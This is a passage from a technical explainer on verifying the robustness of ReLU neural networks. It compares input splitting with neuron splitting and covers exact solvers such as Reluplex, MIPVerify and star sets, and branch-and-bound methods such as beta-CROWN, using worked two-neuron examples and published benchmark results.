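With intervals, a smaller box never gives a looser bound. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) states the corresponding result for linear programs, where the bounds on two halves always lie within the bound on the whole. CROWN doesn't have this property, because its rule can give a worse slope for a smaller box. For ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 0.9, the rule gives a lower slope of 0 and the exact lower bound, 0. On the right half, from −0.05 to 0.9, it gives a lower slope of 1 and a looser bound of −0.05. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the lower bound for the whole box whenever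 that bound is higher.

### How fast the error falls

On an m-by-m grid, the worst interval bound for the two-neuron network is 0.75 − 2/m, and the worst linear bound is 0.75 − 1/m. The true minimum is 0.75, so both errors are proportional to the cell width.

| Parts per input | Cells | Cell width | Worst interval bound | Worst linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
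| 3 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

This pattern is general. The gap of an unstable neuron, −u·l/(u − l), is at most a quarter of the width of its range, u − l. If every cell is a tenth as wide, the ranges of the first layer's neurons are also a tenth as wide, so the limit on their gaps is a tenth as large.

Anderson and colleagues state that, for networks with one hidden layer, the error of the triangle linear program is at most a constant times the diameter of the largest cell. Their proof assumes that all neurons reach their lowest inputs at the same point, which isn't always true. In the two-neuron network, for example, p is lowest at (−1, −1) and q at (−1, 1). The result still holds because the error can't exceed the weighted sum of the neurons' gaps.

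For interval bounds on ReLU networks of any depth, Wang and colleagues give the limit

error ≤ 2·L·w/N,

where w is the width of the widest input range, N is the number of parts per input, and L is a constant such that the output interval is never more than L times as wide as the widest input. The formula they print for the refined bound includes only N cells, the ones along the diagonal of the grid. With more than one input, those cells miss most of the box. The guarantee requires all N^d cells, so the error falls as 1/N while the work grows as N^d.

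The constant L can be very large. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, show that for ReLU networks, L can be set to the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. A layer's norm here is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one of its neurons. Both layers of the two-neuron network have norm 2, so L = 4. Ten layers with norm 5 would give almost 10 million. The resulting error bounds are pessimistic. For the two-neuron network, the bound is 16/m, while the actual error is 2/m.

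Since the error approaches zero as m grows, a verifier that keeps doubling m will eventually prove robustness if the minimum margin is positive. If it also runs the network at the centre of every cell, it will eventually find a counterexample when the minimum is negative, because the margin is then negative throughout some small region. The verifier can run forever only if the minimum is exactly zero.

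Uniform splitting can take a long time to succeed if the margin is small. Suppose the constant in the two-neuron network were 2.075 instead of 2.75. The minimum margin would be 0.075, a tenth of its current value, and intervals would need 27 parts per input, or 729 cells instead of 9. The increase is far steeper with more inputs.

### Counting the cells

Uniform splitting is practical for networks with a few inputs but infeasible for those with thousands. Halving the range of every input gives 4 cells for the two-neuron network and 32 for the five-input aircraft network that Katz and colleagues tested. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, which gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. A CIFAR-10 image gives 2^3072 cells, or about 10^925. If we ignore clipping, the CIFAR-10 split replaces one ball of radius 8/255 with 2^3072 balls of radius 4/255, and a verifier would have to certify each one.

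Splitting the intervals of only some pixel values achieves very little. If a first-layer neuron gives all 3,072 values weights of the same size, each value contributes 1/3072 of the width of the neuron's range. Halving one value's interval removes half of that contribution, so the range narrows by 1/6144, or about 0.016%. Halving the intervals of 20 values produces more than a million cells and narrows the range by about 0.3%.

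Neurons in real networks don't weight every input value equally. In a convolutional network, a first-layer neuron may take input from only 27 values, a 3-by-3 patch of pixels in three colours. If these have equal weights, halving the interval of one value narrows the neuron's range by 1/54, but doesn't affect first-layer neurons whose patches don't contain that pixel.

Uniform splitting is more practical when a few parameters describe the whole set of images. For example, to certify an image under changes in rotation, scale, brightness and contrast, a verifier could cut each of the four ranges into ten parts. This gives 10,000 cells, which a fast bounding method can process. Cutting each range into 100 parts, however, would give 100 million cells. A later section covers the verifiers that use uniform splitting in this way.

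Researchers who split inputs describe the same limit. In *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, Everett, Habibi and How (2020) consider input splitting particularly promising when relatively few inputs are uncertain, as in many control systems. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) split inputs for the aircraft networks but split neurons for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, because neuron splitting scales to high-dimensional inputs.

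### Are equal parts the best parts?

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove a result in favour of equal parts, though only for semidefinite relaxations. Such a relaxation is exact when its matrix has rank one, meaning that a single vector multiplied by itself produces the whole matrix. For networks with one hidden layer, they define a measure of how far the solution is from satisfying one condition for rank one, and show that this measure is at most

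¼ · (sum over all inputs of the squared width of that input's widest part).

If a verifier splits the range of just one input into p parts, the widest part is at least 1/p of that range. Equal parts achieve exactly this width, so the uniform partition gives the lowest possible value of the limit.

This doesn't prove that uniform splitting minimises the error, because the formula is only an upper limit on an indirect measure of the error. The formula also doesn't contain the network's weights, so it leads to equal parts for every network. Equal parts are therefore a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about the network.

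With other relaxations, unequal parts can be clearly better. In the two-neuron network, cutting x1 at 0 gives a worst linear bound of 1/12, or about 0.08. Cutting it at 0.6 raises the worst bound to about 0.42, above the 0.25 from the four-cell grid. The low margins are near x1 = 1, so a narrow cell is more useful there.

For the triangle linear program, the 2021 paper doesn't recommend splitting into equal parts. The relaxation error comes from unstable neurons, so the natural places to cut are the surfaces where a neuron's input is zero. These surfaces are usually slanted, so the resulting parts usually aren't boxes. For a single hidden layer of n neurons, cutting along all n surfaces removes the error but can require solving 2^n linear programs. Choosing the best few surfaces in the first layer is NP-hard, so Anderson and colleagues choose the neuron whose weighted gap contributes most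 to an upper bound on the error.

Reducing the limit on the error doesn't guarantee a better bound. In the two-neuron network, cutting only where p = 0 reduces the limit from 2 to 1, but the actual error was already 1, and the worst bound stays at −0.25. Cutting where q = 0 as well gives the exact minimum.

The choice of cut can matter a lot, as experiments on a small classifier of iris flowers show. The classifier had four inputs and three ReLU neurons, and was tested on L-infinity balls of radius 0.1 around ten inputs. The linear program without cuts certified none of the ten. Cutting along the recommended neuron's surface certified all ten, while cutting along either of the other two surfaces certified none. Cutting raised the average time from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds.

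Another experiment measured how the benefit of splitting changes with the number of inputs. It used two-layer networks with random weights and 100 neurons in the first layer. For the semidefinite relaxation, the verifier split the range of one input in half. The table below shows how much this tightened the bound.

| Inputs | Normally distributed weights | Uniformly distributed weights |
|---|---|---|
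| 5 | 11.85% | 3.44% |
| 10 | 1.98% | 5.47% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.06% |
| 40 | 0.49% | 0.74% |
| 80 | 0.02% | 0.84% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.51% |

With 20 inputs, most of the benefit is gone, although the computation still takes about twice as long. This agrees with the calculation for pixels, since one input matters less when there are many others. The experiment used only one network and one input point for each entry, so the individual percentages mean little, but the decline appears with both kinds of weights.

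For the linear program, which cut along a neuron's surface, the gains ranged from 0 to about 8% and showed no clear trend. Almost half of the 12 values are below 4%, although Anderson and colleagues describe the gains as relatively constant, between 5 and 10%.

Halving the range of one input can still help in deeper networks when there are few inputs. In a separate test on networks with five inputs and two to six hidden layers, it tightened the semidefinite bound by 5% to 20%.

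### Practical advantages of a fixed grid

Uniform splitting needs no rule for deciding which cell or input to cut next. The user chooses m, and the program doesn't compute gradients or compare candidate cuts during the run. This makes the program easier to write and check.

The cells are independent, so processors can check them in parallel without exchanging results. With a fixed grid, the program can hand out equal batches at the start. Verifiers that choose cuts during the run can also work in parallel, but they have to distribute the work as it appears. ReluVal, for example, repeatedly halves boxes that fail, and some boxes need many more cuts than others. Wang and colleagues, who built it, found that most processors were often idle while a few finished the difficult parts, so they had to add a procedure that moves work between processors during the run.

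The running time is also easy to predict. If bounding one cell takes a millisecond, 10,000 cells take about ten seconds on one processor, whether or not the proof succeeds. This estimate is reliable for methods such as interval propagation or CROWN, which do about the same amount of work for every cell. It is unreliable if the verifier runs a complete method inside each cell, because the time for that can vary by a factor of thousands.

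A failed run can still certify part of the range. If a verifier cuts rotations from −10 to 10 degrees into twenty parts and only the last part fails, it has certified the image from −10 to 9 degrees. The user can then examine the remaining degree separately. If the user instead doubles m, the number of parts, each new part lies inside an old one, so the verifier only has to check the two halves of the part that failed.

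## How do exact solvers settle whether a ball is safe?

Exact solvers use the fact that a ReLU network is linear wherever the set of active neurons stays the same. They examine the active and inactive cases of an unstable neuron separately, rather than enclosing the neuron between two lines. Once every neuron's state is fixed, no relaxation error is left, and a linear program finds the exact minimum margin for that combination of states.

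The two-neuron network from the previous sections has margin f = 2.75 − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), where p = x1 + x2, q = x1 − x2, and the inputs x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, which gives four cases.

| Neuron for p | Neuron for q | Margin in this case | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2.75 − 2·x1 | 0.75 |
| Active | Inactive | 2.75 − x1 − x2 | 0.75 |
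| Inactive | Active | 2.75 − x1 + x2 | 0.75 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The exact minimum is therefore 0.75, whereas the triangle program gave −0.25. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2^n cases, whether the image has two input values or 3,072. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of these cases.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

A satisfiability solver looks for values that meet every constraint in a list. When it checks robustness, the constraints describe the ball, the network and a wrong classification.

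Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly adjusts those outside their limits, while keeping all the equations true. Reluplex gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. It repairs these violations in much the same way as it repairs violated limits.

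Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which violates the ReLU, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5.
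4. The first neuron's input equals x, so x becomes 0.5 and the second neuron's input becomes −0.5. The second neuron's output is already 0, as it should be, and the search ends.

Reluplex found a solution here without splitting into cases. In harder problems, repairs can keep undoing one another indefinitely, so the 2017 program splits on a neuron after repairing it five times, an approach called lazy splitting. It solves the problem with the neuron active and, if necessary, with the neuron inactive. Each split also narrows the ranges of other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed the state of all the rest.

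The Reluplex experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much this helped. They used the 45 networks of the prototype aircraft system. Given eight simple queries and a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved every query, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three, and four general-purpose satisfiability solvers each solved at most two. Gurobi was fast when it didn't have to split into cases and timed out whenever it did.

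More demanding properties took much longer to prove. One such property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four. The proofs averaged 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits each. The splits were nested 47 deep on average, so the program never had to split on most of a network's 300 neurons.

For one test input, Reluplex found a counterexample in the L-infinity ball of radius 0.05 in 24 seconds, but took 609 seconds to prove the ball of radius 0.025 safe. A search can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof has to rule out every case.

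### Marabou and NeuralSAT: learning from failed cases

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, has replaced the original repair procedure with DeepSoI as its default (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). DeepSoI adds up how far the current values violate all the ReLUs and tries to reduce that total to zero. If it can't, Marabou splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. Marabou also computes CROWN-type linear bounds after every split, which can settle a whole group of cases before the solver examines any of them individually.

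Solvers can save further work by recording why a case failed. Suppose a solver proves that no counterexample has neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. This fact is called a conflict, and it holds everywhere in the search. Whenever the solver later makes neuron 3 active, it can also make neuron 7 active without testing the inactive case. If the solver has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the first five alone, it can undo the last three together, as Reluplex already did.

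Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built NeuralSAT around conflict learning. It assigns each neuron a true-or-false variable for "active" and alternates between logical deductions on these variables and linear bounds on the network. On the two-neuron network, a solver of this kind could proceed as follows:

1. Assume that the neuron for p is inactive. The margin is then at least 0.75, so any counterexample must have this neuron active.
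2. Keep it active and assume that the neuron for q is inactive. The margin is again at least 0.75, so the neuron for q must be active too.
3. With both active, the margin is 2.75 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.75. No cases remain, and the network is robust.

NeuralSAT also restarts when a search runs too long. It discards its decisions but keeps the recorded conflicts, then splits on neurons in a different order. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 difficult robustness problems for CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions used conflict learning, so the experiment doesn't measure its effect. α,β-CROWN, which splits neurons without learning conflicts in this way, solved all 60.

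A solver can also reuse recorded conflicts in other proofs. A smaller ball around the same image contains no new inputs, so every conflict from the larger ball still holds. Similarly, when a verifier splits the input box, conflicts from the whole box hold in each cell. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* adds this reuse to Marabou and reports speedups of up to 1.9 times on tasks that include finding the largest robust radius and verifying with input splitting.

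### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. This makes it possible to describe a ReLU exactly. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output y, the encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints give y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. If a = 1, the second and fourth give y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. A stable neuron needs only one linear equation and no variable a.

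If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle from the earlier section. A mixed-integer solver starts from this relaxation. In the two-neuron network, its first linear program gives a bound of −0.25 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, with a = 0.75 for both neurons. Since a must be 0 or 1, the solver picks one neuron, here the one for p, and tries both values. Setting a = 0 raises the bound to 0.75, so that half needs no further splitting. Setting a = 1 leaves the bound at −0.25, so the solver also splits on the neuron for q and gets a bound of 0.75 in both parts.

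This takes five linear programs, one more than checking the four cases directly. But when a large network has 100 unstable neurons, a single bound that succeeds after 10 splits settles up to 2^90 cases.

Tight values of l and u can greatly reduce the number of splits. Some earlier encodings used a range from −M to M instead of l to u. For a neuron between −0.2 and 2.2, this widens the range to −2.2 to 2.2 and increases the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line from about 0.18 to 1.1.

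Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured the effect with their verifier, MIPVerify, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. On an MNIST network with 4,804 neurons and a radius of 0.1, MIPVerify took 3.5 seconds per image on average. With symmetric bounds it took 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing the neurons' ranges, and it timed out on 3% of the images. Computing the ranges over all possible images, instead of only those in the ball, raised the average to 58 seconds, excluding a one-off computation of about an hour.

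MIPVerify first computes l and u with interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for the neurons that this does not prove stable. This reduced the average time from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds.

The table below gives some of the main results, which are now historical. The final search had a time limit of 20 minutes per image. The counterexamples column includes images that the network misclassified without any perturbation.

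| Network and training | Radius | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, linear relaxation in the loss | 0.1 | 95.62% | 4.38% | 0% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, same design and method | 0.3 | 74.21% | 25.79% | 0% | 5.1 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, semidefinite relaxation in the loss | 0.1 | 69.19% | 14.36% | 16.45% | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, linear relaxation in the loss | 2/255 | 49.80% | 49.84% | 0.36% | 22 s |
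| CIFAR-10, residual, linear relaxation in the loss | 8/255 | 22.40% | 77.29% | 0.31% | 15 s |

The first row gives the first exact robust accuracy computed for an MNIST classifier at this radius. Checking all 10,000 test images took about 10 hours on eight processors. Exact solvers can also find counterexamples that attacks miss. On an MNIST network of the same design trained for radius 0.4, projected gradient descent found counterexamples for 39.22% of the images, but counterexamples existed for 48.98%.

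The result in the last row is less impressive than the network's size suggests. The network had 107,496 neurons, far more than earlier complete verifiers had handled, but it misclassified 73% of the unchanged images. Each of those images is its own counterexample, so only the other 27% required a search.

Tjeng and colleagues also report that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change for MNIST images. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the comparison is rough.

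### Star sets

Satisfiability and mixed-integer solvers search for a counterexample. Exact reachability instead computes every output the network can produce on the ball, then checks whether any is wrong. NNV and nnenum do this with star sets, which are zonotopes with added linear constraints.

Star sets suit ReLU networks because both operations they need are simple. A linear layer changes the formulas for the neurons' values and leaves the constraints alone. Cutting the set where a neuron's input is zero adds one constraint and leaves the formulas alone. The exact method goes through a layer neuron by neuron:

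1. Check whether the neuron's input changes sign within the set. If it doesn't, keep the set whole.
2. If it does, cut the set in two where the input is zero.
3. On the negative side, set the neuron's value to zero. On the positive side, leave it unchanged.

For the two-neuron network, the original box has x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The neuron for p cuts it along e1 + e2 = 0, and the neuron for q cuts both halves along e1 − e2 = 0. This produces four triangular sets, one for each row of the first table in this section. The cuts are diagonal because the weights determine their direction, whereas a grid's cuts are parallel to the axes.

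Unlike AI2, exact star sets keep the pieces separate after each cut without losing precision, so NNV can return the complete set of counterexamples instead of just one. However, the number of pieces can double at every unstable neuron. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that larger input sets tend to produce more pieces because more neurons change sign within them. To limit this growth, *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) also offers an approximate version that encloses an unstable ReLU in the triangle and adds a new term instead of cutting.

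On the aircraft networks, exact star sets were on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). In the 2023 comparison by Duong and colleagues, nnenum settled all 186 queries about these networks, more than any other tool. Exact star sets have been less successful on images. In the same comparison, nnenum settled 68 of 203 CIFAR-10 problems on networks with 17,000 to 62,000 neurons each, while NeuralSAT settled 187 and α,β-CROWN 190.

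### What makes a ball hard to settle?

With the MNIST results of Tjeng and colleagues, we can directly test whether pixels or neurons determine how hard verification is. Every network in the table below has 784 inputs, and the radius is always 0.1. The fourth column counts the classes that simple bounds ruled out before the exact search.

| Network and training | All neurons | Unstable neurons | Classes ruled out | Mean time |
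|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Small convolutional, linear relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Large convolutional, linear relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The average time varies by a factor of almost 90, although the number of pixels never changes. The time doesn't follow the total number of neurons either, since the network with 500 neurons took nearly seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The clearest comparison is between the two small convolutional networks, which have the same design. The one trained on adversarial examples has more than four times as many unstable neurons as the other and took almost 40 times as long.

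The number of unstable neurons only partly explains the solving time. The last network has fewer of them than the fourth but took more than twice as long. Simple bounds ruled out none of its rival classes, so the solver had to check them all. Loose bounds can also make a solver split on more neurons before it can resolve a case. On the last network, a semidefinite verifier certified 372 images on which MIPVerify timed out.

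The number of pixels affects the difficulty indirectly. Within the ball, the input of a first-layer neuron can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Extra pixels make a neuron more likely to be unstable if they add to this sum. They also make each linear program larger.

Having very few inputs also makes exact solving easier, because many combinations of neuron states can't occur. With two inputs, three neurons correspond to three lines in a plane, which divide it into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight combinations is impossible. With five inputs, a first layer of 50 neurons allows at most about 2.4 million combinations. With 784 inputs, all 2^50 (more than a quadrillion) may be possible. This helps explain why exact star sets work well on the aircraft networks but, as *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026)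 states, are often infeasible for high-dimensional inputs. Once there are at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons, this limit disappears, and extra pixels can't add more combinations in that layer.

### Exact solvers in current tools

Current verifiers rarely start by applying an exact method to the whole problem. They first try attacks and fast bounds, which settle the easy cases and identify stable neurons. The tool descriptions Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition show several ways to combine these steps with exact methods. α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer program on smaller networks, with l and u from its optimised linear bounds. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, can pass difficult parts of a problem to a mixed-integer solver. NNV searches for counterexamples, then tries increasingly precise star-set approximations, and usually leaves exact analysis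 until last. NeuralSAT still relies on conflict learning. For larger networks, the leading tools mostly split neurons and compute fast bounds on graphics processors, which the next section explains.

Some of these programs can also split inputs, but they use this only for small problems. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, by default it splits input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs and splits on neurons otherwise. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Duong and colleagues included input splitting in NeuralSAT for small problems such as the aircraft networks, but they consider it too computationally demanding for larger image classifiers.

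## Why do the strongest verifiers split neurons rather than pixels?

The leading verifiers combine fast bounds with the case distinctions of the exact solvers. They compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, divide the problem in two if the bound isn't positive, and repeat this on each part. This method, called branch and bound, works with any kind of split, so a verifier could halve the range of one pixel value at each step. For image classifiers, most of the strongest verifiers fix the state of a neuron instead.

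### Branch and bound as an algorithm

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe a general algorithm that includes Reluplex and several other complete verifiers as special cases. It keeps a list of open parts, which at first contains only the whole problem:

1. If the list is empty, report "robust". Otherwise, take a part from the list.
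2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in this part. If the bound is positive, the part is proved, so return to step 1.
3. Run the network on a promising image from the ball, such as the one where the relaxation has its lowest value. If the network misclassifies the image, report a counterexample and stop.
4. Split the part in two, put both halves on the list and return to step 1.

The designer still has to decide which part to take next, how to bound it and how to split it. Bunel and colleagues take the part with the lowest bound, which can help find a counterexample early. For a proof, the order matters less, because the verifier has to rule out a counterexample in every part. Each split replaces one part with two, so a proof that ends with k parts takes 2k − 1 bounding calls.

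In neuron splitting, the verifier chooses an unstable neuron with input z and divides the problem into two parts. One part adds the condition z ≥ 0 and replaces ReLU(z) with z. The other adds z ≤ 0 and replaces ReLU(z) with zero. This removes the gap between the ReLU and its upper line in both parts. As in Reluplex, the split can also narrow the ranges of other neurons and make some of them stable.

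This rule makes the search complete. If the ball has n unstable neurons, every neuron has a fixed state after at most n nested splits. The problem is then linear, as in the exact solvers, so a linear program finds the exact minimum margin. The search ends with at most 2^n parts. Input splitting has no such last step, because a verifier can keep halving a cell forever.

Most searches stop long before they reach that limit. Ugare and colleagues work through a proof for a network with four ReLUs. Splitting all four in every branch would give 16 final parts, but the proof needs only five parts and nine bounding calls.

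### Two inputs: halving wins

The two-neuron network from the previous sections has margin f = 2.75 − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), where p = x1 + x2, q = x1 − x2, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Branch and bound with neuron splitting and linear bounds runs as follows.

| Call | Part | Lower bound | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole box | −0.25 | Split on the neuron for p |
| 2 | p inactive | 0.75 | Proved |
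| 3 | p active | −0.25 | Split on the neuron for q |
| 4 | p active, q active | 0.75 | Proved |
| 5 | p active, q inactive | 0.75 | Proved |

The proof takes five bounding calls and ends with three parts. Halving the range of x1 gave bounds of 1/12 and 17/12, so input splitting needs only three calls and two parts.

Input splitting works better here because halving the range of x1 narrows the ranges of both neurons at once. Fixing the neuron for p as active doesn't narrow the range of q, which can still be anywhere between −2 and 2. Bunel and colleagues give the same argument for input splitting in general. Narrower inputs make it easy to tighten the ranges in every layer, while splitting a neuron may not help with the layers before it. Halving an input range also never produces an empty part, whereas splitting neurons can produce combinations of states that no input satisfies.

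But the advantage of neuron splitting depends on the size of the margin. Suppose the constant is 2.075 instead of 2.75, so the true minimum is 0.075. Neuron splitting still needs five calls, because each final part has an exact bound. A uniform grid with linear bounds now needs 14 parts per input, or 196 cells.

### Thousands of inputs: the order reverses

To adapt the example to images, let x1 be the average of k pixel values and x2 the average of k others, with each value between −1 and 1. The neurons have the same ranges as before, and the true minimum margin is still 0.75. Neuron splitting makes the same five calls whether k is 1 or 1,000.

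Input splitting becomes much harder. Halving the range of one pixel in the first group narrows the range of x1 by only 1/(2k) of its width. Suppose the verifier halves the ranges of a share s of the pixels in that group. In the worst cell, all of these pixels lie in their upper halves, and the linear bound is

2.75 − 4·(3 − s)/(4 − s).

This is positive only if s is greater than 0.8. The verifier has to halve nine pixels when k = 10, which gives 512 cells, and 81 pixels when k = 100, which gives about 2.4 × 10^24 cells.

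A verifier needs fewer cells if it stops splitting each one as soon as its bound is positive, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with k. Each halving raises the bound by an amount proportional to 1/k, so every path through the search needs a number of splits proportional to k.

The example favours neuron splitting because it has only two neurons. With 500 unstable neurons, neuron splitting could in principle need 2^500 parts. But splitting a neuron once removes its whole gap, however many pixels feed into it. The number of parts therefore depends on how many unstable neurons must be split to complete the proof, which can be small even if the image is large.

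The aircraft networks are the opposite case. They have only five inputs, so a few halvings narrow the ranges of many neurons.

### What Bunel and colleagues measured

Bunel and colleagues compared both kinds of splitting on networks of very different sizes. Their programs BaB and BaBSB split inputs, while reluBaB and BaBSR split neurons. BaB halves the widest input range, and BaBSB halves the range expected to give the largest improvement. ReluBaB takes the first unfixed neuron in the earliest possible layer, and BaBSR ranks the neurons by a score.

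The comparison also included three existing neuron splitters (Reluplex, Planet and Neurify) and the mixed-integer encoding MIPplanet. Each program ran on one processor core.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Input splitting | Neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions, 500 problems | 6 | Fast | Reluplex and Planet very fast, reluBaB much slower |
| Aircraft networks, 188 problems | 5 | BaBSB solved 98.40% in one hour | Reluplex solved 79.26% in two hours |
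| TwinStream, 81 problems | 5 to 25 | BaB and BaBSB did worst | Better than input splitting, but behind MIPplanet |
| MNIST, easy problems, 100 seconds each | 784 | BaBSB solved some | BaBSR did best, the other four solved none |

On the aircraft networks, BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. BaBSB also had tighter bounds and a faster linear solver, so the speedup can't be attributed to input splitting alone. BaB and reluBaB are a fairer comparison because both use tight bounds and a simple splitting rule, and they performed about equally well.

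TwinStream is an artificial benchmark in which the neurons of each layer closely resemble one another. Its results show that input splitting can fail even when a network has few inputs.

Splitting neurons did not always beat splitting pixels on MNIST. On the "easy" problems, which MIPplanet solved within 100 seconds, four of the five neuron splitters solved none in that time and so did worse than BaBSB, which splits pixels. One of the four, ReluBaB, had the tightest bounds of all the neuron splitters but took too long to compute them. The fifth, BaBSR, succeeded with looser bounds and a better way to choose which neurons to split.

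Bunel and colleagues then ran BaBSR on harder problems, allowing an hour for each. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and radii from 0.14 to 0.175, it clearly outperformed MIPplanet. On a smaller network with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR did much better on easy problems, but MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits.

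None of these experiments isolates the effect of splitting neurons rather than pixels for image classifiers. BaBSB solved linear programs to find the neurons' ranges, while BaBSR used bounds that were faster to compute. BaBSB also had to estimate the effect of halving each of the 784 pixels before every split. Later papers still treat the question as settled. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) cites the comparison as evidence that input splitting works better only on small networks with few inputs. The calculation with averaged pixels supports this conclusion more strongly than the MNIST experiment does.

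### How beta-CROWN bounds a part

BaBSR solves a linear program for every part. On the larger MNIST network, each program took more than two seconds, so BaBSR could bound fewer than 1,800 parts in an hour. In 2021, Shiqi Wang, Huan Zhang and others published beta-CROWN, which replaces these linear programs with back-substitution, so a graphics processor can bound many parts in one batch.

Ordinary back-substitution has a weakness when neurons are split. Its last step finds the minimum of a linear function over the whole ball, including images that don't belong to the part. This can make a proof impossible. Consider the margin

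g = 0.5 + 2·ReLU(p) − p,

again with p = x1 + x2 and both inputs between −1 and 1. The term −p reaches the output directly, as it could in a residual network, where some connections skip layers. In fact g equals 0.5 + |p|, so its minimum is 0.5. CROWN's rule gives the ReLU a lower slope of 1, which yields g ≥ 0.5 + p and a bound of −1.5.

The verifier now splits on the neuron. In the active part g = 0.5 + p, and in the inactive part g = 0.5 − p. Over the whole box, each function has a minimum of −1.5, so the verifier still has no proof, and it has no neurons left to split. The minimum for the active part occurs at (−1, −1), but p is negative there, so that point lies outside the active part.

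Beta-CROWN builds the split condition into the function. In the active part it subtracts β·p, where β is zero or any positive number:

0.5 + p − β·p.

Since p is never negative in this part, subtracting β·p never raises the function there. The minimum of the resulting function over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the part. With β = 0.5 the bound is −0.5, and with β = 1 it is 0.5, the exact minimum. In the inactive part the verifier adds β·p instead, and β = 1 again gives 0.5.

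Mathematicians call β a Lagrange multiplier. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, set out the procedure for a full network:

1. Start from the margin and work backwards, as in CROWN.
2. At each ReLU layer, replace the fixed neurons with z or zero and the unstable neurons with one of their two lines.
3. For each split neuron in that layer, add its multiplier to the coefficient of z if the neuron is inactive, or subtract it if the neuron is active.
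4. At the pixels, compute the minimum over the ball directly from the coefficients.
5. Adjust the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, and repeat.

The bound is sound for any nonnegative multipliers, so the verifier can stop optimizing them at any step. Once every neuron is fixed, the best multipliers give the same exact minimum as the linear program. If a part's conditions contradict one another, it contains no images, and suitable multipliers can raise the bound high enough for the verifier to discard the part.

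### Fewer parts through extra constraints

Fast bounds don't help much if the number of parts grows too quickly. Ferrari and colleagues point out that each split improves the bounds less in larger networks, and in networks not trained for certification, because so many neurons are unstable. Their verifier, MN-BaB, therefore adds the multi-neuron constraints from PRIMA when bounding each part.

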